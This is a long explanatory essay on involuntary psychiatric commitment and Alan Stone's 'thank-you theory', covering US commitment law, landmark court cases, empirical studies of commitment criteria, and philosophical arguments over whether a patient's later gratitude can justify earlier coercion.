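# The thank-you theory of psychiatric commitment: can later gratitude justify coercion, or influence by AI?

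## What is involuntary commitment, and why did its justification come into dispute?

Involuntary commitment, or civil commitment, is the legally authorised detention of a person in a psychiatric hospital without that person's agreement. It is a civil procedure, so the state does not accuse the person of a crime. Every US state has a law allowing it, and other countries have their own versions, known in Britain as sectioning. Anyone who defends the practice has to explain why doctors may hold and treat a psychiatric patient who says no, when they may not do the same to a patient who refuses a heart operation. One explanation is the thank-you theory, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone named in 1975. It holds that the patient would later be grateful, and that this gratitude justifies the earlier force. Stone was writing just as American courts were rejecting much of the older reasoning for commitment.

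Commitment usually starts with an emergency. The police, a relative or a doctor brings someone to a hospital, which may hold that person for a short time without a court order. Testa and West (2010), two psychiatrists who reviewed American practice, put the limit at two days to about two weeks, depending on the state. To keep the patient longer, the hospital needs a hearing, at which the patient has a lawyer and a judge decides. (In the United Kingdom, a tribunal with a judge, a doctor and a lay member reviews detentions.) Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Addington v. Texas* (1979), American states have had to prove their case by "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard is higher than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary lawsuit but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Some scholars put it at about 75 per cent certainty, according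 to *Civil Commitment and the Mental Health Care Continuum* (2019), a history and guide from the US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration.

A committed patient may still refuse medication, and outside emergencies the staff need further authority to override the refusal. According to SAMHSA's *Legal Tools Throughout the Behavioral Health Care Continuum* (2026), some states require a court hearing, while others leave the decision to a review by professionals. Detention and forced medication are therefore separate acts of compulsion, and a patient who faces both may later approve of one and resent the other.

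How often people are committed or held in an emergency depends heavily on where they live. For 2015, SAMHSA estimated that states committed on average about 9 of every 1,000 people with a serious mental illness, with Hawaii at 0.23 and Wisconsin at 43.8. For emergency holds, *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review of recent American law, cites rates from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. Differences in illness can hardly explain gaps that large, so law, local habit and record-keeping must account for a good part of them.

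### Two powers of the state

American lawyers trace commitment to two state powers. The police power is the power to protect the public from harm, and it also allows a state to quarantine people with a dangerous infection. *Parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", is the power to act for people who cannot look after their own interests. It comes from medieval English law. When a landowner lost his reason, the King took charge of the land, spent the income on the owner and his household, and returned whatever was left once the owner recovered.

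Under the police power, a judge asks how likely the person is to hurt somebody. Under parens patriae, the judge asks whether the person can decide for themselves and whether hospital would do them any good. Danger to oneself does not clearly belong under either power. The law professor La Fond (1981), in *An Examination of the Purposes of Involuntary Civil Commitment*, wrote that confining suicidal people mainly falls under the police power, but could equally count as parens patriae because the state is acting for someone who cannot seek their own good. SAMHSA's history raises the possibility that the whole dangerousness standard is really about care, because no state uses ordinary commitment to confine dangerous people who are not mentally ill.

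Later gratitude can only help justify commitment under parens patriae, the state's power to protect people who cannot care for themselves. If a judge confines a man to stop him attacking his neighbour, the neighbour is safer whether or not the man is later grateful.

### The turn to dangerousness

For much of American history, a need for treatment was enough to justify committing someone. In the nineteenth century, a relative typically proposed the admission and a physician certified it for an indefinite period. In 1860 a clergyman in Illinois had his wife, Elizabeth Packard, committed because she was exploring religious ideas outside his Presbyterian faith. The doctors diagnosed "moral insanity" and the asylum kept her for three years. She won a lawsuit afterwards and campaigned for stricter procedures, which many states adopted. But under those procedures some patients sat in jail waiting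 for a lawyer or a trial. In 1951 the National Institute of Mental Health published a model law that returned the decision to doctors, and many states followed it. By 1955 state and county psychiatric hospitals had more than 550,000 beds.

The lawyers who attacked this system in the 1960s and 1970s objected to paternalism, the practice of overriding people for their own good. *Developments in Law and Psychiatry*, a chapter in the *American Handbook of Psychiatry*, traces their argument to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, where he wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him.

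The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz took the argument furthest. He held that "mental illness" is a misleading name for problems in living, and that locking up someone who has broken no law is imprisonment, whatever the doctors' motives. In 1970 Szasz, the lawyer George Alexander and the sociologist Erving Goffman founded an association to abolish involuntary hospitalisation. Szasz did not object to psychiatry that patients freely choose.

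Several American courts moved towards Szasz's position, though none went as far as he did. On 29 October 1971 two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, and took her to a mental health centre in Milwaukee. A county judge authorised her continued detention three times without notifying her. At a hearing on 24 November she offered to seek treatment as an outpatient, but the judge committed her for thirty more days and gave no reason except that she was "mentally ill".

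Lessard sued on behalf of everyone in Wisconsin in her position, and a federal district court found the state's procedure unconstitutional in *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972). The three judges required the state to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, an "extreme likelihood" that the person would do immediate harm to themselves or someone else. The proof had to include a recent act, attempt or threat. The judges also required a preliminary hearing within 48 hours and a full one within two weeks, and told courts to order full-time hospitalisation only as a last resort. The Supreme Court twice sent the case back, and the district court reinstated its order in 1976.

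The judges observed that people with physical illnesses may choose whether to go into hospital, and argued that people with mental illnesses should have the same choice unless the state can prove that the illness leaves them unable to make it. They offered this in support of the danger test, but it better fits a test of the ability to decide, since a person can be unable to decide without being a danger to anyone.

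The other landmark case concerned Kenneth Donaldson, whom a Florida county judge committed in 1957 after his father reported that he had delusions. The state hospital held him for nearly 15 years without treatment, for long periods in a room with 60 patients. He had never harmed anyone. A halfway house offered to take him, and an old college friend offered four times, but the superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every time. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not confine "without more" a non-dangerous person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of family or friends.

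Lawyers still argue over those two words. The justices expressly declined to decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat him, because nobody had treated Donaldson. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* nonetheless presents the case as making dangerousness a requirement for all commitment, and many others read it that way. Because the opinion is narrower than that, it left room for a justification based on treatment, and Stone offered one the same year.

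Legislators mostly chose instead to allow commitment only when a person was dangerous. Washington, DC had adopted this standard in 1964. California followed in 1969, adding "grave disability", meaning an inability to meet one's basic needs for survival. By the end of the 1970s, practically every state had rewritten its law to require danger or something close to it.

### The psychiatrists' complaint

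Many psychiatrists thought the reformers had gone too far. The best-known protest came from Darold Treffert, who directed a state mental health institute in Wisconsin. His *Dying with Their Rights On* (1974) described a 49-year-old woman with anorexia whose family and physician asked a court to order psychiatric observation. The judge found no immediate danger and let her go home, where she starved to death three weeks later. Treffert also described a 19-year-old student who had barely survived an overdose. She denied that she was still suicidal, and lawyers told her family that she did not qualify for commitment. She left the hospital and hanged herself the next day. Treffert argued that people have a "right to be rescued" as well as a right to be free.

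These stories are hard to read, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Treffert collected deaths and had no matching count of people whom the new rules had spared a pointless confinement, though he acknowledged that such people existed. Both women were also in grave danger, but officials applied the law too narrowly to protect them. A looser test of danger might have saved them without a return to commitment for treatment's sake. His complaint about people who are ill but not dangerous rests more on his less dramatic examples, such as the family whose life slowly deteriorates around a psychotic mother whom nobody can persuade to see a doctor. Testa and West make the same point about the decades since. They write that under a danger standard, the system does not intervene until the person is suicidal, violent or grossly unable to cope, and relatives have to watch each stage of the decline.

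The new laws may not have kept many such people out of hospital. SAMHSA cites a research review by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who found that the statutes had changed commitment rates, and the kinds of people committed, less than expected. One likely reason is that judges, lawyers and psychiatrists tended to cooperate in hospitalising anyone they all thought clearly needed it, as the sociologist Carol Warren saw when she watched hearings in California. So the gap the psychiatrists described may have been more in what the law allowed than in what hospitals did. Lawmakers have since widened the criteria anyway. California extended its definition of grave disability in 2023, and New York amended its standard in 2025 to cover people who cannot meet their basic needs for food, shelter or medical care.

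### Capacity and insight

If danger is not the test, some other criterion must determine which patients doctors may overrule and which they must obey. This distinction rests mostly on two ideas, which people often confuse.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. It is specific to each decision, so a man may be able to decide about his rent but not, the same afternoon, about his medication. A person can have capacity and still choose badly. Some US states include lack of capacity among their criteria for commitment.

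Insight, in psychiatry, means recognising that one is ill and needs treatment. This overlaps with agreeing with the doctor, so a patient who disagrees can be taken to lack insight. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in a separate opinion in Donaldson's case, wrote that effective treatment begins when the patient acknowledges his condition, and he counted Donaldson's steady refusal to do so in the superintendent's favour. Yet Donaldson had earned his own living for about 14 years before his commitment, and he found a responsible job in hotel administration as soon as he was released. Whatever his diagnosis, he was right that he could manage outside the hospital. La Fond warned of circular reasoning when the inability to make responsible treatment decisions becomes a ground for commitment. If refusing treatment proves that a person cannot decide about treatment, no patient can refuse and still count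 as competent.

### One patient, asked twice

An invented case helps separate the kinds of agreement involved. Ruth is 41 and lives alone. In March she is eating almost nothing because she believes her landlord is poisoning her food. She has threatened nobody. Her sister brings her to a hospital, and she refuses admission. A judge commits her, and after a second hearing the staff give her antipsychotic medication over her objection. By June she is home and back at work. A researcher asks her whether the admission was right, and she says it was.

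The familiar kind of consent comes before the act, and Ruth did not give it in March. Advance consent is a competent person's agreement to something that others will do to her later, even if she then refuses. In January, while well, Ruth could have signed a psychiatric advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment a person wants if she loses capacity. SAMHSA reports that in many states a "Ulysses" clause stops the signer from revoking the directive until her capacity returns. If Ruth had signed such a directive, the doctors in March could have weighed her earlier wishes against her refusal.

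Hypothetical consent is the consent that a reasonable person, or Ruth herself with a clear mind, would have given. Nobody gives it, so her doctors or the judge have to infer it. They can do that in March, when the decision has to be made, but they can get it wrong, and Ruth can't correct them.

In June, Ruth gives retrospective approval, a later judgement that an earlier act done to her was right, needed or justified. Her approval is real and her own, but it came three months after the act. Some writers call such approval retrospective consent and treat it as if it had the force of consent given beforehand, but calling it consent assumes the point in dispute. Nobody had her permission in March, and nothing she says in June can change the evidence the judge and the doctors had then.

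Her answer in June may still bear on whether the March decision was justified, but it is unclear how. It could be a sign that what she said in March came from her illness, or that the doctors guessed correctly what she would want with a clear head. It could also mean only that, after weeks on the ward and a course of medication, she has come to agree with her doctors. If she had said no, someone would have to decide whether that counted against the admission or merely showed that she still lacked insight.

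## What did Alan Stone propose, and was it adopted?

Alan Stone was a professor of both law and psychiatry at Harvard. In 1973 a branch of the National Institute of Mental Health commissioned him to write an inexpensive survey of mental health law and left him free to give his own opinions. He and his assistant, Clifford Stromberg, finished the main text by April 1974, more than a year before the Supreme Court decided Donaldson's case. *Mental Health and Law* (1975) mostly covers existing law, but in discussing civil commitment Stone proposed his own test, which he called the Thank You Theory.

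Stone was trying to save parens patriae. Courts had struck down the old need-for-treatment laws partly because they were vague. Stone kept treatment as the purpose of commitment but set specific conditions, all of which a patient had to meet. Jonas Robitscher (1978), reviewing *Mental Health and Law*, quoted Stone's claim that the essential conditions give "moral content and legal justification" to parens patriae.

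### The five conditions

Ruth, the invented patient who was barely eating because she thought her landlord was poisoning her food, would probably pass Stone's test, though much depends on the details.

The patient must have a severe mental illness that psychiatrists can diagnose reliably, meaning that different psychiatrists would give her the same diagnosis. Critics of psychiatry were arguing at the time that diagnosis was too subjective to justify locking anyone up, and this condition partly addresses that objection. Ruth meets the condition if two psychiatrists agree that she is psychotic.

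To qualify, she must also face major distress if she is not treated. Ruth is frightened and losing weight, so she meets this criterion. A man who hears voices but lives contentedly with them would not meet it, even if his neighbours find him strange.

Treatment must be available, and there must be good reason to expect it to work. Antipsychotic drugs often relieve delusions like Ruth's.

Her refusal must be incompetent, meaning that she lacks the capacity to decide about treatment. If Ruth refuses because she believes the landlord has bribed the nurses, her refusal comes from the delusion. But if she says that she took the same drug five years ago and could not bear the side effects, she is giving a reason that a well person might give. Under Stone's test she then goes home, even though she is ill, distressed and treatable. The older system did not require doctors to release such a patient.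 The incompetence requirement also helps Stone answer Mill's objection to paternalism. In *Developments in Law and Psychiatry*, Stone pointed out that Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties".

Under the last condition, the judge has to ask whether a reasonable person as ill and unhappy as this patient would give up a certain amount of freedom "in that particular institution" in exchange for treatment with the results it usually has in similar cases. A reasonable person in Ruth's state would probably accept a few weeks on a decently staffed ward for a good chance of eating without fear. Nobody would accept the hospital that held Kenneth Donaldson without treating him. So a court with the same evidence about Ruth could commit her to one hospital but would have to refuse to commit her to another.

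To apply this condition, a judge needs reliable figures on how well a hospital's patients do, and the hospital has an incentive to overstate its results. Stone hoped that peer review would help. Congress had recently created Professional Standards Review Organizations, in which doctors checked other doctors' care, and Stone wanted an improved version to vouch for the quality of treatment.

The case that fails is a real one, described by Appelbaum (1984) in *Hospitalization of the Dangerous Patient*. A 19-year-old man entered hospital after his wife left him. He said he was afraid of losing control and harming her, and that he had access to 15 guns. He had no psychotic symptoms, and the doctors diagnosed antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights. Two days later he denied any wish to hurt anyone. His wife telephoned to say she was terrified and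 wanted him committed.

Under Stone's conditions he did not qualify for commitment, because the staff did not expect further hospital care to help him and Appelbaum reported no sign that illness stopped him from understanding his situation. The staff asked for commitment anyway because they thought he might be violent and knew that nobody could sue them if a court released him. The court released him, and several days later the hospital heard that he had "beat his father senseless".

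### Whose thanks?

Stone's reviewers disagreed about what the thank-you theory requires, though it does not require doctors to get the patient's actual thanks. Roger Peele (1976), in a review of *Mental Health and Law*, wrote that the theory depends on whether the particular patient, once rational again, would say thank you for the confinement and treatment. Robitscher quoted the passage about a reasonable person's bargain, which concerns what a sensible stranger would choose beforehand.

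A patient's later gratitude does not always match the result of Stone's test. Suppose Ruth has distrusted medication all her adult life and, when well, would rather live in fear than take it. A reasonable person would accept the bargain, so the judge commits her, but she will not be grateful. Another patient might recover by luck on a filthy ward where hardly anyone improves, and be thankful for the rest of his life. But a reasonable person who knew the ward's record would have refused the bargain, so his commitment fails Stone's test.

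On either version, someone has to decide on commitment before the patient can say whether they are grateful. Peele reported that Stone saw effective treatment, among other things, as necessary to secure the thank-you. Stone probably meant that his conditions justify a commitment, and that gratitude would follow when they were met. If so, one angry patient would prove little, but if most patients left angry, either the conditions or the way doctors applied them would be wrong. Whether thanks alone could justify force is a separate question, though the theory's name makes it easy to assume Stone thought they could.

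Ruth had a second hearing before the staff medicated her. Stone also recommended a hearing for a protesting patient, but for more drastic treatments, which Peele listed as psychosurgery, electroconvulsive treatment, insulin therapy, aversive therapy, carbon dioxide inhalation and highly addictive drugs. Ordinary antipsychotics are not on the list, so under Stone's proposal Ruth would apparently have received hers on the basis of the first hearing. This fits the theory's idea of a bargain, because a hospital that detained Ruth without treating her would take her freedom and give her nothing in return.

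### Why leave danger to the criminal law?

Stone wanted the criminal courts to handle dangerous behaviour again. He doubted that psychiatrists could predict it. Peele, who was running a large public hospital in Washington, found him especially persuasive about danger to other people. Peele thought that psychiatrists could at best predict danger to oneself, mostly by judging whether a person was too ill to look after themselves.

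If nobody can predict violence with near-certainty, a law that requires near-certainty will stop almost all commitment. Stone called this "abolition disguised as reform". He also thought such a law would select the wrong patients. Most people with psychosis are not dangerous, so hospitals would have to release them, even though many respond to treatment. The courts would instead send dangerous people, many of whom, like the 19-year-old, have conditions that hospitals treat badly or not at all. Stone feared the wards would turn into jails with psychiatrists as the wardens.

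Some of this seems to have happened. In *Civil Commitment Standards and Patient Mix*, Segal (1989) compared first admissions to psychiatric hospitals in the United States with those in England and Wales. In 1955, when doctors in both places could commit people for needing treatment, the patients' ages were similar. By 1980 American hospitals admitted much younger patients, while those in England and Wales still tended to admit older people. Segal also reviewed research on crime by former patients in America. Before the early 1960s they offended about as much as everyone else, or somewhat less. By the late 1970s they offended more, apparently because hospitals were admitting more people who already had criminal records.

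The comparison is rough because elderly Americans were moving into nursing homes over the same years, which would have made the hospital population younger under any law. Italy changed its law in the opposite direction. It dropped dangerousness as a ground for commitment in 1978, and the share of women among new patients then rose, as one would expect if the old rule had selected violent men. Together with the American crime figures, this makes it likely that Stone was at least partly right.

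The 19-year-old's attack on his father shows a weakness in Stone's solution, which is that criminal courts mostly act after a crime. The young man had told a hospital about his fears, but until the attack there may have been nothing to charge him with. Appelbaum observed that the public and the police often see hospitals as the only place to hold someone who looks dangerous but has not yet broken the law. A hospital also can't simply call the police, because in many states that would be an illegal breach of confidentiality.

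At the same time, the courts were giving psychiatrists a further reason to hold on to the dangerous people Stone was asking them to turn away. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient intends violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Some later courts went further and blamed therapists for almost any violence by their patients. According to Appelbaum, many clinicians responded by admitting every dangerous patient, whether or not a hospital could help.

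A defender of Stone can reply that society accepts this kind of risk from everyone else. The police do not detain a jealous husband with 15 guns just because a psychologist thinks he is likely to use them, and it is hard to see why a diagnosis of an untreatable condition should change that. This reply is good in principle, but it is very hard to give to the man's wife, who bears the risk.

### From theory to model law

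Other psychiatrists soon took up the idea. Loren Roth (1979), in *A Commitment Law for Patients, Doctors, and Lawyers*, proposed an openly paternalistic statute. He argued that doctors should treat a psychiatric patient by force only if the patient is incompetent to decide about treatment or there is an emergency. Unlike Stone, he still allowed the civil commitment of dangerous people, with one procedure for patients the state confines for their own good and another for those it confines under the police power. Writers often merged the two proposals into the "Stone-Roth criteria", which are essentially the five conditions that Ruth had to meet.

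Stone and Stromberg then turned the approach into a full statute, published in 1983 as *A Model State Law on Civil Commitment of the Mentally Ill*. It became the American Psychiatric Association's model law. Under it, a court could commit even a dangerous person only if they were also incompetent and treatable. That would have kept the 19-year-old out of hospital in every state that adopted it. Appelbaum thought few states would adopt it, given how strongly some people had reacted. He noted that several states had recently allowed commitment for treatment again, but all had added this to the danger standard instead of replacing it.

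Bloom, Shore and Treleaven surveyed Oregon's judges in connection with Stone's theory in *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute* (1979). Ten years later, Oregon courts could still commit only people who were dangerous or unable to meet their basic needs, and a 1985 bill to widen the criteria had failed. For *Investigators' and Judges' Opinions About Civil Commitment* (1989), McFarland, Faulkner and colleagues sent questionnaires to the judges and to the mental health workers who investigate each case for them. Of the 92 investigators who replied, 56 wanted broader criteria. Of the 46 judges, 15 were in favour, 14 were against and 14 had no opinion.

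Some of the hesitation was about money. Washington State had widened its criteria in 1979, and an Oregon task force heard that the change had overloaded the hospitals there and pushed out voluntary patients. Overcrowding is also a problem under Stone's theory, because each extra patient on a crowded ward makes the bargain worse for all the others, until a reasonable person would no longer accept it.

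By the early 1990s a number of states had adopted some kind of clinical criteria and others were considering them, according to *Need-for-Treatment Criteria for Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1992). But legislators tended to adopt only parts of Stone's list, and a later Alabama statute was far from what he wanted. It required continued distress without treatment and an inability to make a rational decision about treatment, both similar to criteria on Stone's list, but it also required a real and present threat of harm. It even provided for committing a dangerous person for whom no treatment was available.

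### How many more people would it have committed?

Both sides tended to assume that Stone's criteria would let doctors commit more people. This appealed to psychiatrists who disliked the danger standard. Civil libertarians feared it and cited Washington as a warning.

In *An Empirical Comparison of the Stone and Dangerousness Criteria for Civil Commitment*, Hoge, Appelbaum and Greer (1989) checked the assumption in Massachusetts. They applied both Stone's criteria and the state's existing law, which required danger, to 503 patients seen in an emergency setting. Only 35 patients, or 7 per cent, were committable under Stone's criteria, and 32 of them were also committable under the existing law. Switching to Stone's criteria would therefore have made three more people committable but reduced the total number whom doctors could commit.

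The main reason is probably that a patient has to meet every condition. If, for illustration, 60 per cent of emergency patients met each of the five, and meeting one had no bearing on the others, fewer than 8 in 100 would meet them all. The danger standard requires less. A suicidal patient may qualify while fully able to discuss treatment, and a violent one may qualify even if no treatment exists. These seem to be the patients Stone's criteria exclude. Segal, citing a simulation by Hoge and colleagues, wrote that the patients most likely to be excluded were those dangerous to themselves and those with personality disorders.

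The first of those groups is a problem for Stone because his conditions can rule out patients who would later have said thank you. Suppose a depressed woman wants to die but can explain her diagnosis and the likely effects of treatment. If her refusal counts as competent, Stone's conditions leave her free to go, though she might well be grateful later to whoever had stopped her. Her release is much harder to accept than that of a man whom the hospital cannot help.

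*Stone-Roth Model of Civil Commitment and the California Dangerousness Standard* (1982), an earlier study by Monahan and colleagues, found more overlap. It looked at patients whom doctors were committing under California's danger standard. The examining psychiatrists judged that 86 per cent of them were also committable under the Stone-Roth criteria. The two results measure different things. The California figure is the share of committed patients who would have stayed committable, but the study could not identify anyone Stone's criteria would have added, because everyone in the sample already met the danger standard.

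The Massachusetts sample probably missed some such people, because police officers and relatives learn which patients a hospital will accept. Segal described how an officer who spends an hour or two driving someone to an emergency room, only to see the staff turn that person away, becomes reluctant to bring in the next one. After years of a danger standard, many of the quiet, deteriorating patients Stone had in mind would never have reached the emergency room for Hoge and colleagues to count. Three is therefore likely too low, though nobody knows by how much.

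Ordinary doctors also might not apply the five conditions as strictly as researchers do. Segal cited two studies of patients admitted involuntarily under older need-for-treatment laws. Only 31 per cent of the patients in one study, and 36 per cent in the other, fitted the description in the statute.

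## How could thanks given later justify force used now?

A patient can meet all five of Stone's conditions and never be grateful, so anyone who appeals to later thanks needs a further argument. In Ruth's case it would go like this:

1. In March Ruth refuses admission, and her illness distorts her judgement.
2. If doctors commit and treat her anyway, she will probably recover.
3. Once she has recovered, she will approve of what they did.
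4. Doctors may act against a person's will if she will approve of it once her judgement is clear.
5. Therefore the doctors may commit Ruth in March.

Premises 2 and 3 are predictions, which researchers can check. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and it is ambiguous because later approval could matter for at least three reasons. It could be retroactive permission for the commitment. It could be evidence that the commitment was good for Ruth, or that it fitted values she had held all along. Or doctors could use it as a forecast. If most patients like Ruth end up approving, a general policy of committing such patients might be right even though some of them never approve.

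The idea is a little older than Stone's book. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asked why parents may overrule their children. He answered that children lack some of the capacities they need to decide rationally, but he also set a moral limit on the parents' power, that the child should eventually come to see that the parents were right. He described the restrictions as a "wager" on that later recognition, and coined the phrase "future-oriented consent" for what the child will come to welcome, rather than what the child welcomes now.

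For Dworkin, the child's immaturity gives parents their right to interfere, and the approval they expect from the child later limits how they may use it. This view is narrower than the claim that later thanks justify force. A father can expect his daughter to see the point one day of being made to learn arithmetic, but not of being forbidden to have friends.

Dworkin was also wary of extending the idea to adults. Some philosophers had argued that overruling an irrational adult does not really interfere with his freedom, because we only do what he would do himself if he were rational. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from hiding a real interference in this way. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on actual consent, including consent given afterwards. In Carter's version, it is enough that the person would consent if asked, or after learning some relevant fact.

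### Later approval as permission

Consent normally has to exist when the act begins, because it settles what the other person may do. A patient who agrees to an operation lets the surgeon start, and she can still tell the surgeon to stop. Approval given three months later comes too late to do either. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, held that people keep a right until they give it up. If Ruth had a right in March not to be locked up, she still had it when the judge committed her. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later words could remove an earlier right, and wondered whether they would have to cause something in the past.

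Criminal law takes the same position. A victim who forgives an assault may persuade a prosecutor to drop the case, but the assault remains a crime. In *It's Good to be Autonomous*, Witmer-Rich (2011) used this rule to work out why consent matters in law. One theory, from Mill, is that consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests. If that were the only reason, courts should accept consent given afterwards, since people know most about an event once they have lived through it. But courts reject it completely. Witmer-Rich concluded that the law better fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that making one's own choices is itself part of a good life, so choosing for someone takes something from them even if you correctly guess what they will like.

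Chwang (2009) gives the fullest defence of late permission in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argued that the core of consent is an attitude of not minding, in which a person gives up any claim to compensation. People can consent to something they don't want, as when a man agrees to eat at his friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were going to his own. People can stop minding after an act as well as before it. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's in a dissertation and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang had not wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so.

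This is much less convincing when the stakes are higher. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) describes a patient who agrees to surgery on a broken nose but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what people will like, reshapes the nose anyway, and the patient loves it. Sun argues that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In a second version, the patient is upset at first but no longer minds after a few years. On Chwang's account, the surgeon would then have done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. The dissertation example shows only that people often overlook a small liberty, which they can do even when they have a fair complaint.

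Chwang made an exception for sexual matters. He accepted that a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later, because something so intimate needs special rules. A forced injection during commitment also intrudes on someone's body, so a similar exception would probably cover it.

Thanks are an especially poor substitute for permission. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws a man's bag into a river. Neither knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad it happened and still demand payment for his wet belongings. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, describes a man whose wife leaves him and who later falls in love with someone he adores even more. He may think his first wife did him a favour, but if the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation, she can't use his later happiness to show that he did.

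Ruth's approval in June does not justify the force used in March, whether or not she was able to decide at the time. A defender of commitment can rightly point out that the patient with the broken nose was thinking clearly and Ruth was not. But if Ruth was unable to decide, the doctors needed another reason to act, such as the danger that she would starve and the likelihood that treatment would work, and they already had that reason in March. If she was able to decide, her refusal should have been enough to stop them, and her approval came too late to change that.

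### If the patient dies or changes her mind

Suppose a car kills Ruth in May, on the day she leaves hospital. If her later approval was needed to justify committing her, the commitment was wrong only because she died before she could give it. Husak raised this objection against Dworkin using the example of Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds his ice cream until he eats his vegetables. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to judge the rule, his father still has not wronged him.

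Chwang replied that we can judge an act by what actually happens or by what the person acting reasonably expected, and that we should use the same method whether consent comes before or after the act. If we judge by what actually happens, bad luck can also undermine ordinary consent. A surgeon who is tricked into thinking that a patient has agreed operates without permission through no fault of her own. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did Ruth's doctors, who had good reason to expect her approval and failed to get it only because of an accident.

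This answers the objection about luck, but Chwang conceded that if we judge by expectations, the moral authority comes from the justified expectation of consent and not from the consent itself. Ruth's doctors would then be relying on their forecast in March and would not need her thanks in June. If we judge by what actually happens, they would have to wait until June to find out whether they had been allowed to act. Husak complained that this doesn't help a father who has to decide what to do at dinner.

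A patient can also give her approval and later withdraw it. In *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?* (1994), which Chwang quotes, Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should say when someone is grateful for an act but later regrets it after a further change of values. She wondered how many times a person may change our verdict in this way. Suppose Ruth is thankful in June, but reads her hospital records in December and is furious. If her approval is a kind of permission, the commitment was right from June until December and then became wrong.

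Chwang answered that people also waver before an act, and that we already have ways of handling this. If someone says no while sober and yes while drunk, we go by the sober answer even though the drunk one came later. This works when one answer comes from a clearer mind, but it doesn't help with Ruth if she is equally well in June and December.

### Later approval as evidence

A more modest claim survives these objections. Wertheimer (1993), in *A philosophical examination of coercion for mental health issues*, distinguished what coercion is from what justifies it. Given that distinction, if Ruth approves in June, her approval may show that her refusal deserved less weight than it seemed to at the time. It doesn't cancel her refusal or change the fact that the hospital coerced her in March.

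Death and changes of mind are then much less of a problem. If Ruth dies in May, the commitment still either served her or didn't, and we have only lost her testimony about it. If she is thankful in June and furious in December, we have conflicting evidence and must ask what she learned in between. Even Husak, who thinks a person's later opinion is irrelevant to whether an act was justified, accepts that people can often judge an event's effect on them better long after it happened.

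How much we can learn from later approval depends on the kind of mistake the patient was making. Dworkin used the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a man who believes that he will float upwards if he jumps out of a window. This man doesn't want to be hurt, but he is wrong about what will happen. Dworkin contrasted him with a driver who knows the risks of a crash but finds it too much trouble to fasten his seat belt. After a bad accident, the driver might well admit that the trouble was not so great. But he would be changing how he weighs the trouble against the risk, and Dworkin observed that we are more reluctant to allow force when people differ over values.

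Ruth resembles the man at the window. She wanted to live, but she was wrong about the food. When she says in June that the admission was right, she is applying the values she had in March to facts she now sees correctly. Her case differs from that of a man who had always preferred hearing voices to being sedated, but who leaves hospital preferring sedation. His approval may be sincere, but it is mostly evidence that he is content today, and only weak evidence of what he wanted before.

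A patient's later approval is also better evidence about the harm she escaped than about her ability to decide. *Weak Paternalism* separates the two in Mill's work, and holds that the cases where Mill allowed interference involve both a flawed decision and a harmful result. Ruth can say that she was starving and is glad she did not die, but she is a less reliable witness on whether, in March, she could understand and weigh what the doctors told her. A patient who had been fully able to decide might be just as glad, as the man with the new nose was.

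A patient's yes is weak evidence if patients would say it whether or not commitment helped them. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that commitment helped Ruth. If 80 per cent of the patients it helped later call it right, and only 20 per cent of the others do, her yes raises that chance to 80 per cent. But if half of the others also say yes, perhaps out of politeness or because the treatment changed their standards, her yes raises it only to about 62 per cent.

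Ruth's opinion in June comes too late to help the judge who decides in March, but it can inform later decisions about her. If she falls ill again in two years, her verdict on the first commitment will be a better guide to her wishes than any figure about patients in general. A clear condemnation should count as heavily against committing her again as thanks would count in favor.

Approval used in this way is really evidence of benefit. Pope (2005) argues similarly in *Monstrous Impersonation* that even the few successful consent-based arguments for overriding people who are competent to choose ultimately rest on beneficence, the aim of doing someone good. He advises policymakers to stop straining to show that the person "consented" and to ask openly whether the benefit outweighs the lost liberty.

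### The patients who never approve

Some patients never say that their commitment was right. If later approval were what made commitment permissible, doctors would have wronged every one of these patients. But approval may instead be evidence that the commitment was justified. In that case, we need to know why a patient never gave it before we can tell how much its absence counts against the commitment.

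Patients who die or move away leave no evidence either way. If a patient is still psychotic and still objects, we learn little about whether the first refusal was sound, since the illness may explain both objections. But the patient's condition is fairly good evidence that the treatment failed, and the hope that it would work was a large part of the case for using force.

The objections that are hardest to dismiss come from patients who recover, understand what happened and still think committing them was wrong. One might say that he could bear the voices but not the ward. Another might say that she would have gone in voluntarily if her sister had waited three more days. A well person could have these reasons, and a defender of commitment should accept that some of the people who give them are right.

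If a doctor dismisses every patient who still objects to having been committed as lacking insight, other patients' thanks can't count as evidence for commitment, because the doctor would have claimed success whatever the patients said. A fairer method is to decide first whose answers will count, using a test of decision-making capacity that does not ask about the commitment, and then to accept those patients' answers, whether or not they are grateful.

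### Later approval as a forecast

In March the doctors do not have Ruth's approval. At best they know how earlier patients answered, so the question is whether the state may adopt a policy of committing everyone who meets certain criteria if enough of them will later approve.

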